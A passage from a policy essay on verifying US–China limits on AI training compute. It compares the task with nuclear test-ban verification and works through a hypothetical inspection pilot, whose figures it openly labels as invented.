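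Several proposals cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a reason to do more. The engineering firm Amodo names it as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm is building a pilot that will monitor a rack of H200 chips and re-run some of their computations. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the experiment as evidence that rivals can cooperate on technical matters, and say it helped arms control progress.

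The 1988 precedent supports a narrower claim, because the two governments already had a signed treaty with a numerical limit and mainly gained practice in working at each other's sites. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have no such limit, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt even the talks. Amodo and Lucid also stand to benefit from more funding for verification, though that does not make their proposals wrong.

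### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

In the *War on the Rocks* article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that progress in monitoring could make an agreement less likely. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a certain size. To check this, each country would learn about the other's chips, networks and workloads, and could infer from this how fast the other could mobilise its computing power and which sites did military work.

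Better analysis would extract more information from the same data, including data that a government had stored for years. A host that feared this would release less, leaving the other country less certain that the host was complying. Opponents of the agreement in that other country could then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive access, which would increase the host's fear of spying. Daley points out that the limits of acceptable uncertainty are political. Seismologists chose neither the three on-site inspections a year that the Soviet Union offered in early 1963 nor the seven that the United States wanted.

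Some evidence supports the first part of this cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals like theirs to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Black Sea measurement is a precedent, because American weapons designers reportedly learned more from the published data than the measurement team had thought possible.

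Sealed computers could avoid this cycle by releasing only "yes" or "no", because better analysis inside them would then improve detection without giving the inspectors more to study. Many such answers together could still reveal a pattern, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley therefore wants designers to measure what a system leaks under repeated questioning, and says that nobody yet knows whether designers can limit the leaks against a determined state.

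### A pilot with numbers

Daley proposes joint tests of what a system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The following example uses invented figures to show how two governments could measure the first two.

Each government provides a site with 1,000 chips, running old models that it can afford to expose. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total compute *C* from *N* chips working at a rate *r* for a time *t* is

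*C* = *Nrt*

A site can therefore perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day. The governments set a limit of 10²² training operations a day, which a site would reach in about seven hours if all its chips were training. The chips may run finished models the rest of the time.

Before the trial, both teams watch each site run 40 jobs of known size, half of them training, to calibrate the inspectors' readings against the actual compute used. Suppose the inspectors can then use a power meter and a sample of re-run work to estimate a day's training to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy once claimed for CORRTEX. They decide to report a breach only if their estimate is more than 1.3 times the limit. If a host trained exactly up to the limit, their estimate would still exceed that threshold on 2.5 per cent of days.

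The trial lasts 60 days at each site. A referee secretly orders each host to exceed the limit by 50 per cent on 20 of those days, chosen at random, and to try to hide it. On the other 40 days, the host trains exactly up to the limit. The inspectors do not know the dates or the number of violations. Across both sites, they should detect about 34 of the 40 violations and wrongly report violations on two of the 80 days when the hosts complied.

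The governments would repeat the trial with different levels of access. Each host would list 50 secrets in advance, and its own specialists would count how many the inspectors could have learned, as American specialists did in Field Test 34.

| Access | Uncertainty factor | Violations detected, of 40 | Secrets exposed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | 1.5 | 20 | 3 |
| Also network hashes and re-run samples | 1.3 | 34 | 7 |
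| Also current probes on the chips | 1.25 | 38 | 18 |
| Also inspectors inside the building | 1.2 | 40 | 35 |

The detection figures follow from the uncertainty factors, while the numbers of secrets are guesses. Given these results, negotiators would probably choose the second level, because adding hashes and re-run samples to the power meter detects 14 more violations and exposes four more secrets. Adding the probes detects only four more violations and exposes 11 more secrets. As in 1967, a simple count would be misleading if one secret mattered more than all the rest, so each host should rank its list before the trial. It would also be sensible for each government to rehearse alone first, with its own citizens as inspectors.

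Even a trial of this size would leave considerable doubt. Detecting 34 of 40 violations is consistent with a true detection rate of about 70 to 94 per cent. The inspectors would also have an 87 per cent chance of accusing an honest host at least once in the 80 honest days. Cankaya notes that inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a stray error in a chip's memory. The two sides would therefore need to rehearse what they would do after an alarm, for example re-running more records and then visiting the site.

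The hosts should also get a second attempt at cheating after studying how the inspectors caught them. Plant staff in Field Test 34 got better at cheating once the organisers had corrected early mistakes. Kimpson did not test a host that adapts to the detector.

### Where the comparison with arms control fails

A limit on training compute restricts AI abilities less as software improves, whereas the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons meant the same thing at the joint experiment in 1988 as at the signing in 1974. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after fourteen years a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed about 16,000 times as much compute at the start. The draft agreement on superintelligence acknowledges that advances in AI would weaken it. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by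 using more compute to answer each question, without a new training run.

Calibration would go out of date too. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was usually more than 90 per cent accurate when they trained it on one type of data centre chip and tested it on another, but often less than 50 per cent accurate when they trained it on consumer chips. A method like Kimpson's would need new reference recordings for new software. The seismologists in Geneva could spend twenty years on their network because earthquakes and explosions did not change in the meantime. Daley wants AI trials to run in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

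Chips are also much more numerous than test sites or missile factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had used public sources to identify the facilities that held 15 per cent of them, though it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state that hid 1 per cent of the world's chips would have about 200,000, which it could divide among many small buildings.

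Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because very few companies can make them or the machines and memory they require. If dangerous models come to need less compute, they expect hidden sites to be the first problem to become unmanageable. A pilot at two declared sites would provide no evidence about hidden ones. In a discussion of Cankaya's proposal, a reader objected that it fails if a government can build data centres the other side does not know about. The reply was that this problem was very important but outside the proposal's scope, and that its solutions were more political than technical.

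Finally, the two governments controlled the sites they opened in 1988, whereas private companies own most AI data centres. A company may want to hide its methods from domestic competitors and its own government as well as from foreign inspectors, and it may rent its chips to customers who also have secrets. The chemical industry is a closer precedent than nuclear testing. Chemical companies helped to test inspections and declaration forms, but the United States still needed a new law before it could guarantee foreign inspectors access to private plants. Cankaya expects data centre owners to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.
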